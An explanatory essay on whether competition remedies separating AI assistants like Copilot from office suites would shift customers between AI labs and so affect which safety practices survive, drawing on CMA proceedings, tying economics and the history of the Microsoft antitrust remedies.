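# Could antitrust remedies against bundled AI assistants change which safety practices survive?

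## The question and the four claims behind it

Many people now get an AI assistant as part of software they already use. Microsoft bundles Copilot with its office suite, and Google bundles Gemini with its own. Competition authorities worry that this steers customers towards the software owner's assistant and away from rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some are considering orders that would separate the assistant from the software. These orders would be meant to increase choice and lower prices, but they might also affect AI safety. The companies that train AI models do not all take the same precautions, and an order that moves customers from one company to another also moves revenue and influence.

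A British engineering firm with 300 employees might subscribe to Microsoft 365, the suite that contains Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The subscription includes Copilot Chat at no extra charge. This assistant answers questions, drafts text and works on files that employees upload. If the firm buys the fuller Copilot licence, the assistant can also draw on employees' emails, meetings and chats, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two versions.

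Microsoft decides what the free version contains, and in 2026 it cut that version back twice. On 15 April it removed Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for users without the paid licence, as Imperial College London's *Copilot Chat Changes* (2026) explained to the university's staff. The change depended on a threshold of 2,000 seats, so a firm of 300 keeps the chat panel in Word and a university loses it. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert pointed out that two organisations paying for the same subscription now receive different products. In November Microsoft began to cap how much Copilot Chat unlicensed users get, and administrators can neither see nor adjust the caps, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*.

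Suppose a regulator ordered Microsoft to separate the assistant from the suite. This could happen in Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. Its further inquiries will cover whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether rivals compete with Copilot on level terms, according to *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026).

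After such an order, the engineering firm could buy the suite without Copilot Chat, perhaps for a little less money. Some employees would ask for Copilot back. Others would use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, as a few probably do already, and some would manage without an assistant. The IT manager would have to decide which assistants may access the firm's drawings and contracts. Microsoft's business software reaches more than a million UK businesses and public bodies, according to a CMA figure that Salvador (2026) gives in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. The CMA estimates in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on it for their work. At that scale, these decisions could shift a good deal of business between AI companies, or almost none.

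### Host product, assistant and model

The firm's subscription contains three things that public discussion often treats as one. The host product is the widely used software that the assistant comes with. Here it is Microsoft 365, but elsewhere it may be an operating system, a cloud service or a messaging app. The assistant is the application that employees type into, here Copilot. The underlying model is the trained system that produces the answers, and the lab is the company that trained it.

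Names make the confusion worse. "Gemini" and "Claude" each refer to both an assistant and the family of models it runs on, while "Copilot" refers to an assistant that runs other companies' models. Google owns all three layers: the Workspace office suite, the Gemini assistant inside it and the Gemini models. At Microsoft, the layers have different owners. Microsoft tells customers in *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026) that Copilot comes with models from labs including OpenAI and Anthropic.

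Because the layers are separate, one can change while the others stay the same. From 9 December 2026 Microsoft will switch on Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot for every UK customer that has not made a choice about them, according to *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), a bulletin from ChangePilot, a firm that tracks such changes. Employees will see the same suite and assistant, but some answers will come from a different lab. That lab will process the customer's data on Microsoft's behalf, in the United States according to press reports cited by ChangePilot.

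The opposite case matters more for what follows. If the engineering firm gave up Copilot and bought Claude directly from Anthropic, it would change its assistant but might keep using the same models. So we can't tell which lab gains by counting the customers who leave Copilot. The host can also change, since Microsoft now offers plugins that let Copilot work on files in Google Workspace, a rival's suite.

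The CMA's description of the "productivity software suite" includes the Copilot features inside Outlook, Excel and Word as well as the separate Copilot app, so it treats host and assistant as parts of one activity. Its investigation covers five kinds of product: productivity software, PC operating systems, server operating systems, relational databases and security software. Underlying models are not one of the five.

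### Tying, bundling, defaults and self-preferencing

A company that owns a host product can favour its own assistant in several ways, and people often use "bundling" loosely for all of them.

Tying means supplying one product only on condition that the customer also takes another. Until December 2026 Microsoft sold the paid Copilot licence only to customers who already had a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription; the new standalone licences drop that condition, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). The tie pushed people who wanted the assistant towards the suite, while rival AI companies mostly fear the reverse, a suite that brings the assistant with it. Dropping the condition does not affect the engineering firm, whose subscription still includes Copilot Chat. A tie can also be technical, with no condition in any contract, when a company designs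 its products to work fully only with one another.

Bundling means supplying products together at one price, whether or not the customer can also buy them separately. Google did this in 2025 when it gave Gemini to all Workspace customers and raised the subscription price slightly, while Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for the full Copilot as an add-on, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 users get free Copilot Chat integration*. Copilot Chat is also bundled, and an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA of "free bundled access" to it across a list of Microsoft licences. The engineering firm could still buy ChatGPT, but it would pay for it on top of a subscription price that already covers an assistant. Microsoft also put Copilot into its consumer plans and raised their price in January 2025, and the CMA is looking into whether it misled subscribers in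 doing so, as Corbeels (2026) reported in *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*. That inquiry is separate from the investigation into business software, which does not cover consumers.

A default is the option a user gets by doing nothing. The switch to Claude on 9 December is a default because customers get Claude unless an administrator opts out in the settings. Prices do not change. This default determines which model customers get, but the term more often refers to the choice of assistant, as when a toolbar button opens the host owner's assistant unless somebody changes it.

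Self-preferencing means that the owner of a host favours its own product there over competing ones, for instance by giving it a more prominent place or fuller access to data. The CMA is asking whether Microsoft's control of data flows between its products lets its own services integrate more deeply than competitors' services can. This matters for assistants because Copilot with a paid licence uses a Microsoft feature called Work IQ to read the firm's emails, meetings and documents. A rival that could reach only part of that material would give worse answers even if it ran a better model. The CMA said in May 2026 that it had formed no view on whether any of these issues called for action.

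The distinctions matter because each practice needs a different remedy. Requiring Microsoft to sell the suite without the assistant ends the tie, but customers have little reason to buy the smaller package unless it costs less. The European Commission's settlement over Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat application, therefore included a price difference between suites with and without it. A regulator can address a default by requiring a choice screen, a prompt that makes the user pick from a list. It can address self-preferencing with an interoperability order, which requires the host's owner to let rivals use the same technical connections as its own products. Here, "unbundling remedy" refers to any of these measures.

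### Safety practices and how they end

A safety practice is a specific action that a lab or a host's owner takes to reduce harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, delaying a release when the tests go badly, or logging what an assistant does with a customer's files. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that go into such practices. The two can move in different directions. For example, a lab might double its safety research budget and in the same year shorten its testing before each release. The question here is about practices, and spending figures are an uncertain guide to them.

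A surviving practice is one that labs still follow after market shares and competitive pressure have changed. Suppose a lab gives outside testers a month with each new model before release. The practice could end because the lab shrinks. The lab may keep giving testers the month, but its models would handle fewer and fewer of the world's conversations, and if the lab closed, the practice would end too. The lab may instead drop the practice while business is good, say by cutting the month to a week because a competitor keeps releasing first. Or its rivals may never adopt the practice, in which case it protects only that lab's users and never becomes something that customers or governments expect of every lab.

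These endings require different evidence. Market shares show whether a lab is shrinking, but a lab can keep its share while quietly shortening its tests, and only its published policies and its conduct at each release would reveal that. Finding out whether rivals copy a practice requires looking at the rivals.

### The four claims

One argument is that unbundling remedies will change which safety practices survive by changing which labs have the customers. This argument rests on four claims.

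1. Bundles hold users who would otherwise choose another assistant.
2. A remedy would release many of those users.
3. The released users would move to labs with different safety practices.
4. A lab's market position affects which safety practices it keeps.

In the first claim, "bundle" means any of the four kinds of favouring. The claim is about what users would do without the bundle, which is hard to infer from sales figures. Microsoft states that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Copilot, but that figure includes both satisfied and captive customers, and it would also include a company whose staff mostly use something else. Price is a further complication. According to a report by the research firm GigaOm, cited in the same announcement, Copilot costs an everyday user 63% less than ChatGPT and 84% less than Claude for comparable quality. A firm that uses Copilot because it is cheap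 would keep it after separation, unless the low price depended on the bundle.

The second claim, that many users would switch assistants, depends on people's habits and the design of the remedy. Users may keep a bundled assistant after the bundle ends because staff know it and their IT department has already approved it. What counts as "many" also varies with the company's size, since a shift that Microsoft would barely notice could transform a small lab.

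The third claim holds only if users end up on another lab's models and that lab's safety practices differ from those of the lab they left. A firm that moves from Claude inside Copilot to Claude bought directly meets neither condition. The new lab could be more or less careful than the old one.

The fourth claim shifts from customers to companies. "Market position" covers a lab's share of users, the resulting revenue and the pressure the lab feels from competitors. Because of that pressure, a remedy could affect a lab's conduct even if few customers switched, since the lab would know that they now could.

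The shares in the first three claims multiply, so moderate doubts about each claim combine into a large doubt about the whole. Let *N* be the number of users who receive an assistant with their host product, *h* the share whom the bundle holds, *r* the share of those whom a remedy releases, and *d* the share of the released who end up with a particular lab. That lab then gains *N* × *h* × *r* × *d* users. As an invented example, if a bundle holds 30% of 1,000 employees, a remedy releases a fifth of those, and half of the released choose the same lab, the lab gains 30 users. Its models gain fewer if some of the 30 already used those models through Copilot. The fourth claim can't be multiplied in, since there is no reason to expect safety practices to change in proportion to users. A lab could lose a tenth of its customers without changing its practices, then disband a testing team after losing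 another twentieth.

The four claims also don't establish whether the effect would be good or bad. If users released from the bundle went to a more cautious lab, and the extra revenue let it keep its long testing period, the remedy would help that practice survive. But the new customers might also bring investors and deadlines that shorten the testing period. If the users went to a less cautious lab, the more cautious one could lose the income that had paid for its tests, or it could respond by advertising its caution more.

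### Safeguards inside the bundle

A remedy could also affect safety even if no customer switched labs, because the host product has its own safeguards. Copilot Chat inherits the data protections that a customer has already set up in Microsoft 365. The enterprise versions of the suite add Purview, which guards sensitive data; Entra, which controls who can sign in and what they can reach; and Agent 365, which lets administrators observe and govern agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft is still adding safeguards. According to ChangePilot, Purview's controls against data leaks through AI agents running on employees' computers are due in preview in January 2027 and for general use in March.

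For the firm that replaces Copilot, running Claude, with Anthropic's own Claude application, the lab's tests before release stay the same. The controls around the model may change, including whether anyone logs the assistant's actions, which files it can open, and who can switch it off. The firm might lose protections that came with the suite, or the new application might have equivalent or better ones. An interoperability order could also strengthen protections if it led Microsoft to extend its controls to rival assistants. The CMA has acknowledged that integration can bring legitimate security benefits, and has asked respondents how a remedy could balance openness with security, privacy and reliability.

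## How a bundle can take customers from a better rival

For decades, many economists rejected the claim that bundles keep customers who would otherwise choose a rival product. They argued that a company with a monopoly gains nothing by making its customers take a second product. If they were right, a company would bundle an assistant only because customers liked it that way, and few users would leave when a regulator separated it from the main product.

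Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) traces the argument to Aaron Director's teaching at the University of Chicago. Richard Posner, one of its best-known advocates, illustrated it in 1976 with punch cards. A customer will pay up to a dollar for a calculation that takes one second of computer time and ten cards, which anyone can buy for a cent each. The owner of the only computer can therefore charge 90 cents for the computer time. If the owner insists on supplying the cards itself at ten cents each, the cards cost the customer the whole dollar, and the owner has to give the computer time away.

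### One monopoly, one profit

The same reasoning applies to an office suite and an assistant. Suppose a customer values the suite at £30 a month. Only one company sells it, and supplying one more customer costs that company nothing. The company's own assistant is worth £8 to the customer, and a rival's is worth £10. Each assistant costs £4 to supply, and the customer can use the rival's without the suite.

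If the monopolist sells the products separately, it charges £30 for the suite and makes nothing on the assistant. It would sell its own assistant for as little as £4, leaving the customer £4 better off. The rival can match that by charging £6 for its better assistant, so it wins the sale and earns £2.

Suppose the monopolist sells only a bundle. A customer who refuses it can still buy the rival's assistant, perhaps for as little as the £4 it costs to supply, and gain £6. The bundle is worth £38 to the customer, so the monopolist can charge no more than £32 for it. After spending £4 on its own assistant, it keeps £28. If the rival leaves the market, the monopolist can charge the full £38 and keep £34.

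| | Customer pays the monopolist | Monopolist earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sales | £30 | £30 | £2 |
| Bundle, rival still selling | £32 | £28 | £0 |
| Bundle, rival gone | £38 | £34 | – |

If the two assistants had been equally good, the bundle would have earned £30, the same as the suite alone, which is the Chicago result. Against a better rival, tying loses the monopolist £2 per customer each month, the amount by which the rival's assistant is better. Once the rival leaves, the monopolist gains £4 per customer each month. So on these numbers tying is profitable only if it makes the rival leave soon enough, and stay away long enough, for the gains to exceed the losses.

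While the bundle lasts, the customer ends up with the worse assistant, even though nothing stops them from buying the rival's as well. Someone who already has an assistant worth £8 to them gains only £2 by adding one worth £10, and the rival can't supply it for less than £4.

### Commitment and exit

Whinston pointed out that the Chicago economists had built their conclusion into their examples, in which many firms supply the second product at a constant cost per unit, so no tie could change who is in the market. He instead gave the rival a fixed cost, which it must pay however many customers it has. In the example above, the rival might need £1 per customer to cover a fixed cost such as training its next model. It earns £2 when the products are sold separately, so it stays in the market, but it earns nothing when they are bundled, so it leaves.

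The rival can't save itself by cutting its price. A monopolist that sells only the bundle loses the sale of its £30 suite whenever a customer chooses the rival's assistant, so it would cut the price of the bundle a long way to keep that customer. Whinston calls this "strategic foreclosure".

The threat works only if the monopolist can't easily go back to separate sales. Whinston proved that when all customers value the monopolised product equally and the seller can reverse its decision to tie, tying leads to the same result as separate pricing. A company can make a bundle hard to undo through product design. Whinston mentions accusations that IBM built extra storage into its processors to shut out makers of compatible memory, and that Kodak designed a new film and camera in a format that rivals' products did not fit.

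Microsoft's repeated changes to the Copilot bundle in 2026 look more like a series of pricing decisions than a firm commitment to bundling. Copilot's technical integration with customers' emails and files would be harder to undo.

The rivals have not left the market either. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) examines whether standalone AI companies can survive against competitors that cover their losses from other businesses, and finds that the market is growing fast enough, for now, to support both. The study uses worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Large product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the leading assistants took few users directly from one another, according to the summary in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*. Data on phone apps are a poor guide to office software, where the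 customer is often an IT department. Still, a lab with a large consumer business can lose many office customers before it has to close.

Whinston also found that the Chicago argument holds when nobody can use an assistant without the suite. The monopolist can then charge £34 for the suite alone and offer its own assistant at cost, and the customer will pay the rival up to £6 for the better one. The monopolist earns £34, as much as it would with the rival gone, so it has no reason to tie. A better add-on makes the suite worth more, and the suite's owner can collect some of that added value.

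Assistants fall somewhere between the two cases. ChatGPT works in a browser without any office suite, but an assistant that has to search a firm's emails and drawings needs access to wherever the firm keeps them. The anonymous provider of AI services told the CMA that customers who want a third-party agent to have fuller access to their Microsoft 365 data may also need to buy a Copilot licence. That could be a way to shut rivals out. It could also be a way to charge for access, in which case Microsoft would profit from good rival assistants and have less reason to drive them away.

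### Protecting the suite

The Chicago economists treated the monopoly over the main product as given. In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, Carlton and Waldman (2002) asked what happens when a company that makes an add-on could later make a competing main product. In the first of their model's two periods, only the monopolist can sell the main product, but a rival can sell the add-on. In the second, the rival can sell both.

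Suppose the rival must spend £9 million in all to build an assistant and, later, an office suite. It expects to earn £3 million from the assistant in the first period and £7 million from both products in the second, so it goes ahead. A tie removes the rival's first £3 million. It would now spend £9 million to earn £7 million, so it builds neither product, and the monopolist keeps its suite business. The monopolist may accept a loss in the first period to achieve this. The US Justice Department made a similar argument about Netscape, whose web browser might have grown into a replacement for Windows.

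Carlton and Waldman also described how a monopolist can use its control of an add-on to monopolize whatever replaces the original product. If people come to write reports and build spreadsheets by instructing an assistant, the assistant may replace much of the suite. Microsoft would then have a strong reason to make sure that the assistant is Copilot, even if it lost money doing so.

Both sides in the British inquiry expect AI to change office software but draw opposite conclusions. In its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that new AI tools for writing, spreadsheets, slides and email make Microsoft's position less secure, so regulation is unnecessary. But on Carlton and Waldman's reasoning, an insecure position gives a company a motive for a defensive tie. The anonymous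 provider quotes the European Commission's 2025 decision on Teams, which found that tying Teams to the office suite had helped strengthen Microsoft's position in its core applications.

Another reason the model fits the large AI labs less well is that they have already built their assistants and earn money from consumers and software developers as well as office workers. Losing the office revenue would not stop them from entering the market, but it might persuade them not to build a full replacement for the suite. Fumagalli and Motta (2019), in *Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred*, showed that a tie can be profitable even if a rival is certain to challenge the main product. If the monopolist has driven out competing makers of add-ons, the challenger's customers must buy the add-on from the monopolist, which can then take part of the challenger's profit through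 the add-on's price.

A tie can also discourage rivals from investing. Choi and Stefanadis (2001), in *Tying, Investment, and the Dynamic Leverage Theory*, considered two products that a monopolist sells and customers use together. Each product has a different potential entrant, which must invest in research that may fail. Without a tie, an entrant whose research succeeds can sell its product for use with the monopolist's version of the other. With a tie, it can sell only if the other entrant also succeeds, because customers cannot buy the monopolist's other product separately. If each has an even chance of success, the tie cuts an entrant's probability of a reward from one half to one quarter. Each entrant then spends less on research, which lowers the other's chances further.

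This would describe a lab whose assistant was useless without either Microsoft's cooperation or a successful new office suite from another company. Most labs are not in that position, though one that wanted to sell only deeply integrated office agents might be. According to the passages the anonymous provider quotes, the Commission found something similar in the Teams case, where rival makers of meeting software limited their investment and gave up parts of the market to Microsoft. They stayed in the market, so a count of surviving competitors would have missed the harm.

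### Competing with only one product

Most AI labs sell an assistant but no office suite. Nalebuff's *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) shows why this is a disadvantage even when the incumbent has not cut its prices.

Suppose customers' valuations of a suite are spread evenly between £0 and £100, as are their valuations of an assistant, and the two are independent. Neither product costs anything to supply, and the incumbent charges £50 for each. An entrant with an equally good assistant can charge just under £50 and win the half of customers who value an assistant at that much or more, earning about £25 per person in the market. Now suppose the incumbent sells the two products only as a £100 bundle. Customers who choose the entrant's assistant must then give up the suite, so the entrant wins only those who don't value the suite highly. Its best price falls to about £33 and its earnings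 to about £15 per person. The incumbent's total price is the same as before, and bundling would not have changed its earnings if no entrant had appeared.

An entrant that needs £20 per person to cover its costs would stay out of the market. The effect is weaker if customers can easily afford both the bundle and a separate assistant, or if most of them would happily do without the suite. Few British firms are ready to give up Word and Excel, and those that are can switch to Google, which sells a suite and an assistant together and doesn't have the entrant's handicap.

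In Nalebuff's model of complementary products (*Competing Against Bundles*, 2000), a bundle seller's advantage over firms that each sell one component grows with the size of the bundle. With four or more components, the seller does better by bundling than by selling them separately. Nalebuff suggested that this helps explain why Microsoft Office beat established rivals in each component. Microsoft has added Copilot to a suite that already had more than four components.

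Nalebuff (2005), in *Tied and True Exclusion*, argued that a monopolist can exclude a rival without giving up any profit. Suppose Windows costs $100 and a media player $1. Microsoft makes its player free and raises the price of Windows to $101. Customers who wanted both pay the same total, but the maker of a rival player now has to compete with a price of zero, and it has no other product on which to recover the dollar. Google used the same pricing structure when it added Gemini to Workspace and slightly raised the subscription price. The monopolist avoids losing profit only if nearly every customer wants the second product. A firm whose staff ignored the assistant would pay more for the same suite, and some such firms would leave.

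### When the assistant is free

Many assistants have a free version, which creates a problem that the Chicago economists did not consider. A provider that earns money from each user through advertisements, data or upgrades might want to pay people to use its product, but people would sign up for the payment and never use it. Competition therefore doesn't push prices below zero. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon, 2021) showed that tying lets a monopolist effectively charge less than zero.

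Suppose that in the earlier example, where the suite is worth £30, the monopolist's assistant £8 and the rival's £10, each assistant user also brings the provider £5 a month after costs. With separate sales, the monopolist gives its assistant away, the rival charges up to £2 for the better one, and the monopolist earns £30 from the suite. If the monopolist sells a bundle instead, the rival's best reply is to make its assistant free, which leaves the customer £10 ahead. The monopolist can match that by pricing the bundle, worth £38, at £28. With the £5 from the assistant, it earns £33 instead of £30.

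The monopolist has in effect paid customers £2 to take its assistant by making the suite cheaper. The rival can't make a similar payment. If it could pay each user the full £5 that the user is worth, the monopolist would have to price the bundle at £23 and would earn £28, which brings back the Chicago result. The tie is profitable while the rival is still in the market, and it requires no commitment.

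This describes a consumer assistant with advertisements better than it describes Copilot Chat. Microsoft caps free use, which suggests that, beyond some point, each further question costs the company more than it brings in. The model also assumes that people use only the bundled assistant, since someone who buys the suite but uses the rival's free assistant earns the rival the £5.

A bundle can hurt a rival even when customers use the rival's product. *Why Tie a Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) again uses Windows and a media player as its example. Windows with Microsoft's player is worth $15 to a customer who has to install the player and $20 if the player is built in. Windows with a rival's better player is worth $25. Each player costs $2 to produce.

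Without the tie, customers pay $13 for Windows and $12 for the rival's player. With the tie, they already have a bundle worth $20 to them, so they will pay only $5 more for the rival's better player. The rival's profit per customer falls from $10 to $3, and Microsoft's rises from $13 to $18. Every customer still uses the rival's player, so the $2 spent on Microsoft's player is wasted.

This result matters for assistants because it holds even if no one leaves the market and customers use more than one product. The engineering firm might keep using ChatGPT every day but refuse to pay much for it because it already has Copilot Chat. The bundle would look harmless in usage figures, even though the lab behind ChatGPT was losing revenue that could have paid for testing. An unbundling remedy would then bring that lab more money per customer rather than more customers.

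### Why customers may want the bundle

The extra $5 that customers get from a built-in player is a real benefit, and Carlton and colleagues found that their harmful kind of tie arises only when bundling would have been worthwhile without the rival. Sellers often have good reasons to bundle, since the buyer then negotiates one contract, approves one supplier's security arrangements and sets up one system of permissions. For a firm of 300 people with one IT manager, this convenience may be worth more than a slightly better assistant.

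It is less clear how much of this benefit requires a bundle. Whinston argued in 2001, in a passage that Carlton and colleagues quote, that because software makers can load code separately, the gain comes mostly from saving customers the trouble of acquiring and adding features. He noticed a tension in Microsoft's defence of its browser, since the company said both that bundling was efficient because it saved trouble and that customers could easily add Netscape's browser themselves. The defence of a bundled assistant has the same problem. The bundle saves little work if customers can add ChatGPT in an afternoon, but if adding it takes months of security review, the bundle saves them a lot of work and also makes them unlikely to switch.

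Bundling can also serve customers by making pricing simpler. The economists Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed this for information goods, products such as software and music that cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose an accountant values a spreadsheet program at £9 and an assistant at £3, while a copywriter values them the other way round. If the seller charges £9 for each product, each person buys one and the seller takes £18. If it charges £12 for the pair, both people buy, the seller takes £24, and each person gets a second product at almost no extra cost to the seller. With many products, high and low valuations average out, so the seller can predict what people will pay for the whole collection far better than for any one item.

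Bundling suits assistants less well than spreadsheets because each answer uses computing power. If serving an assistant user costs £4, the seller earns £16 from the bundle and £14 from separate sales, so most of the bundle's advantage has gone. At £7, selling separately earns more, because the bundle gives the accountant an assistant that costs more than it is worth to him. In practice the effect is smaller, because an assistant that nobody opens costs almost nothing and usage caps limit what heavy users cost.

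The same pricing advantage can reduce competitors' research. Bakos and Brynjolfsson wrote in 2000 (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, 2004) that a bundler can capture much of the profit in new markets, so single-product firms may have less incentive to create those markets and bundlers may have more. The effect on safety research would depend on which kind of firm spends more on it.

Banning a tie can also hurt customers. In *Seller-Side Tying of Platform Services*, de Cornière, Jerath and Taylor (2026) studied platforms that require their sellers to use an extra service, such as delivery. When sellers can choose, too few take the service, because a seller that differs from its competitors can charge more. Requiring the service makes sellers compete harder on price, and banning the requirement can leave consumers worse off. Office workers choosing assistants are in a different position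 from these sellers, so the result is a reason for caution about bans in general but provides little evidence about Copilot.

Given these benefits, Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, recommended great caution about intervening even where harm is theoretically possible. They argued that neither courts nor economists can reliably measure the gains and losses from a particular tie. Carlton has served as an expert witness against Microsoft, so he was not defending the company's record. Nalebuff was stricter and would condemn a bundle if the extra price for the second product is less than it costs to supply. Copilot Chat comes at no extra charge, so it would probably fail that test.

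### Using several assistants, and learning from use

Most of these models become weaker when customers use several competing products at once. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025; published in the *American Economic Review*, January 2026) examines this directly for products that become more useful as more people use them. Its main application is Microsoft Teams.

Suppose one customer values the suite at £40 and another at £30, and ignore costs. Each values the monopolist's meeting tool at £8 and the rival's at £10, and either tool is worth £4 more to a customer if the other customer uses it too. If the monopolist sells the products separately, it charges £30 for the suite and earns £60, and both customers choose the rival's tool. Now suppose it sells only a bundle, for £32. The first customer values the suite so much that she would buy the bundle even if the rival's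 tool were free and the other customer used it. The second customer can then get the £4 benefit only by buying the bundle too, and that benefit makes up for the weaker tool. The monopolist earns £64 without making any commitment or driving anyone out.

If some customers can use both tools, this advantage shrinks in proportion. When 60% can, 40% of it remains, and when everyone can, it disappears. Unless everyone can use both, the tie may still be profitable. It can even become more profitable, because the rival may stop cutting its price and sell only to the customers who use both. Choi and colleagues expect large companies with IT departments to use several products easily, so the power of a tie depends on individuals and small businesses. A bundle is therefore more likely to hold the engineering firm than a bank with its own software team. The Commission's Teams decision found that most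 customers settled on one product over time, perhaps keeping another for some of their needs.

Assistants have weaker network effects than meeting software. Two colleagues must use compatible tools to hold a video call, but one can draft with Claude and the other with Copilot. A similar effect could still arise if an assistant improves as people use it. In April 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, began using data from customers on its Free, Pro and Pro+ Copilot plans to train Microsoft's models unless those customers opt out. The anonymous provider complains that competitors can't get equivalent data. A bundle that brought in more users would then make the next version better, which would attract even more users. The strength of this loop depends on how much ordinary use improves a model, compared with spending more on computing power or buying data.

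Economists do not yet appear to have modelled the tying of an AI assistant to an office suite. The closest formal work, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), analyses a dominant company that supplies AI models to other firms and competes with their applications. Such a company could hurt competitors that rely on its models by giving them slower or less reliable access, without raising its price. Besanson and Celani's companion essay, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), describes a pattern in which providers offer generous access at first and tighten it once customers depend on it.

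In the Copilot case, the labs would hold this power. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to Microsoft and also sell ChatGPT and Claude, which compete with Copilot, so either could in principle favour its own assistant. But the economic model assumes a single dominant supplier, and in April 2026 three major suppliers were selling to businesses. If one lab supplied Microsoft badly, Microsoft could also turn to the other.

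## What happened when Microsoft was made to unbundle

The second claim is that a remedy would free many of the users held by a bundle. Microsoft's history is the longest record for testing this. Since 2002, American and European authorities have tried four kinds of remedy on the company: a version of the host product without the add-on, a lower price for that version, disclosure of the technical interfaces that rivals need, and a prompt that asks users to choose a product. Users left Microsoft's product in large numbers only after the prompt, and it is hard to tell how many left because of it.

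### The American decree

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, mainly over its campaign against Netscape's web browser. Windows owed much of its strength to the "applications barrier to entry", in which people want an operating system that runs many programs, and developers write programs for the system that most people already have. A browser could break this cycle, because a program that runs inside a browser works on any operating system. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in 1996 that Netscape wanted to make Windows "all but irrelevant" (Katz and Rogerson 2009, *The Applications Barrier to Entry and Its Implications for the Microsoft Remedies*).

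In 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company, without holding a hearing on the remedy. The appeals court reversed that order in 2001. According to Picker's *Pursuing a Remedy in Microsoft* (2001), the court largely upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned a finding that the company had tried to monopolise browsers. It also told the lower court to reconsider whether Microsoft had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows, but the government then dropped that claim and negotiated a settlement.

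In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly issued final judgments that closely followed the settlement. They banned most of the practices the appeals court had found illegal, gave PC makers more freedom over the software they installed, and required Microsoft to disclose technical interfaces. They applied to "middleware", meaning browsers and other software on which developers can build programs, but left Internet Explorer inside Windows. The judge, the government's lawyers and a technical committee oversaw compliance. In *The Legacy of the Microsoft Case* (2021), a roundtable of lawyers and scholars, Renata Hesse, who represented the Justice Department in the remedy phase, described sitting in conference rooms at Microsoft's headquarters and talking to engineers about their work.

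Customers did not leave Windows. Katz and Rogerson reported in 2009 that Microsoft still had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems. Internet Explorer had about 80% of the browser market by one count, and Netscape's owner, AOL, had stopped supporting its browser in 2008. Companies' dependence on old software helps explain why so little changed. An analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated in 2007 that 70% to 80% of a typical company's programs still required Windows, and installing a different browser did not remove that requirement.

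The judgments were due to last five years. Because Microsoft was so slow to provide some of the technical information, the judge extended that requirement and later the others, and the judgments expired in May 2011. An opinion piece published that month, the Baltimore Sun's *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (2011), concluded that Microsoft's monopoly was as strong as it had been in 1998.

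### Disclosing the interfaces

The delays came from the judgments' requirement that Microsoft license its communications protocols to other developers. These protocols are the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges information with a server, such as the machine that stores a company's files. Microsoft's own server software could use all of them, and licensing was meant to let programs on rival servers work with Windows PCs just as well. The hope was that server software might one day weaken the Windows monopoly, as Netscape's browser might have done.

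Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, found that the protocol-licensing provision was by far the hardest and most expensive part of the judgments to enforce, and that it had not opened the PC market to more competition. The programme failed to attract licensees. They blamed flaws in both the enforcement and the idea itself. The protocols had played almost no part in the trial, and no court had found that Microsoft had used them to shut anyone out.

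The European Commission had a similar experience. In 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding information that competitors needed to build server systems. It ordered disclosure and fined the company €497 million, according to Duvernoy's *European Court of First Instance Upholds Microsoft Decision* (2007). In late 2005 the Commission called Microsoft's compliance "fundamentally flawed", and in July 2006 it fined the company another €280.5 million for continuing shortcomings, according to *EU Court Holds the Antitrust Line Against Microsoft*. The European Court of First Instance upheld the substance of the decision in 2007 but struck down the arrangements for a monitoring trustee. The law and economics scholars Economides and Lianos later compared the European remedies and found that only limited entry by rival server systems had followed.

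A regulator can check whether a company has stopped a banned practice, but a disclosure order is harder to police because the company has to write documentation its competitors can use, and someone outside the company has to judge whether it is good enough. A rival AI assistant would depend on such documentation if it needed to read a firm's emails and drawings.

### Did the case make room for Google?

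The economist Carl Shapiro wrote in 2009 that the American judgments had stopped Microsoft's illegal conduct but had done nothing significant to restore competition. He concluded that "the remedy in the most prominent antitrust case of our era has failed". Philip Weiser, who was leading a group of states in a case against Google, quoted that conclusion in the Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025). Weiser argued that a remedy which merely ends the misconduct lets a monopolist keep what it gained through that misconduct.

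Senator Richard Blumenthal and the law professor Tim Wu argued almost the opposite in a 2018 newspaper article. They said that without the case, Microsoft would have kept its hold on browsers and used it to take over search, social media and video streaming. Both accounts can be partly right, because Shapiro asked whether anyone had challenged Windows, while Blumenthal and Wu asked who had succeeded outside it.

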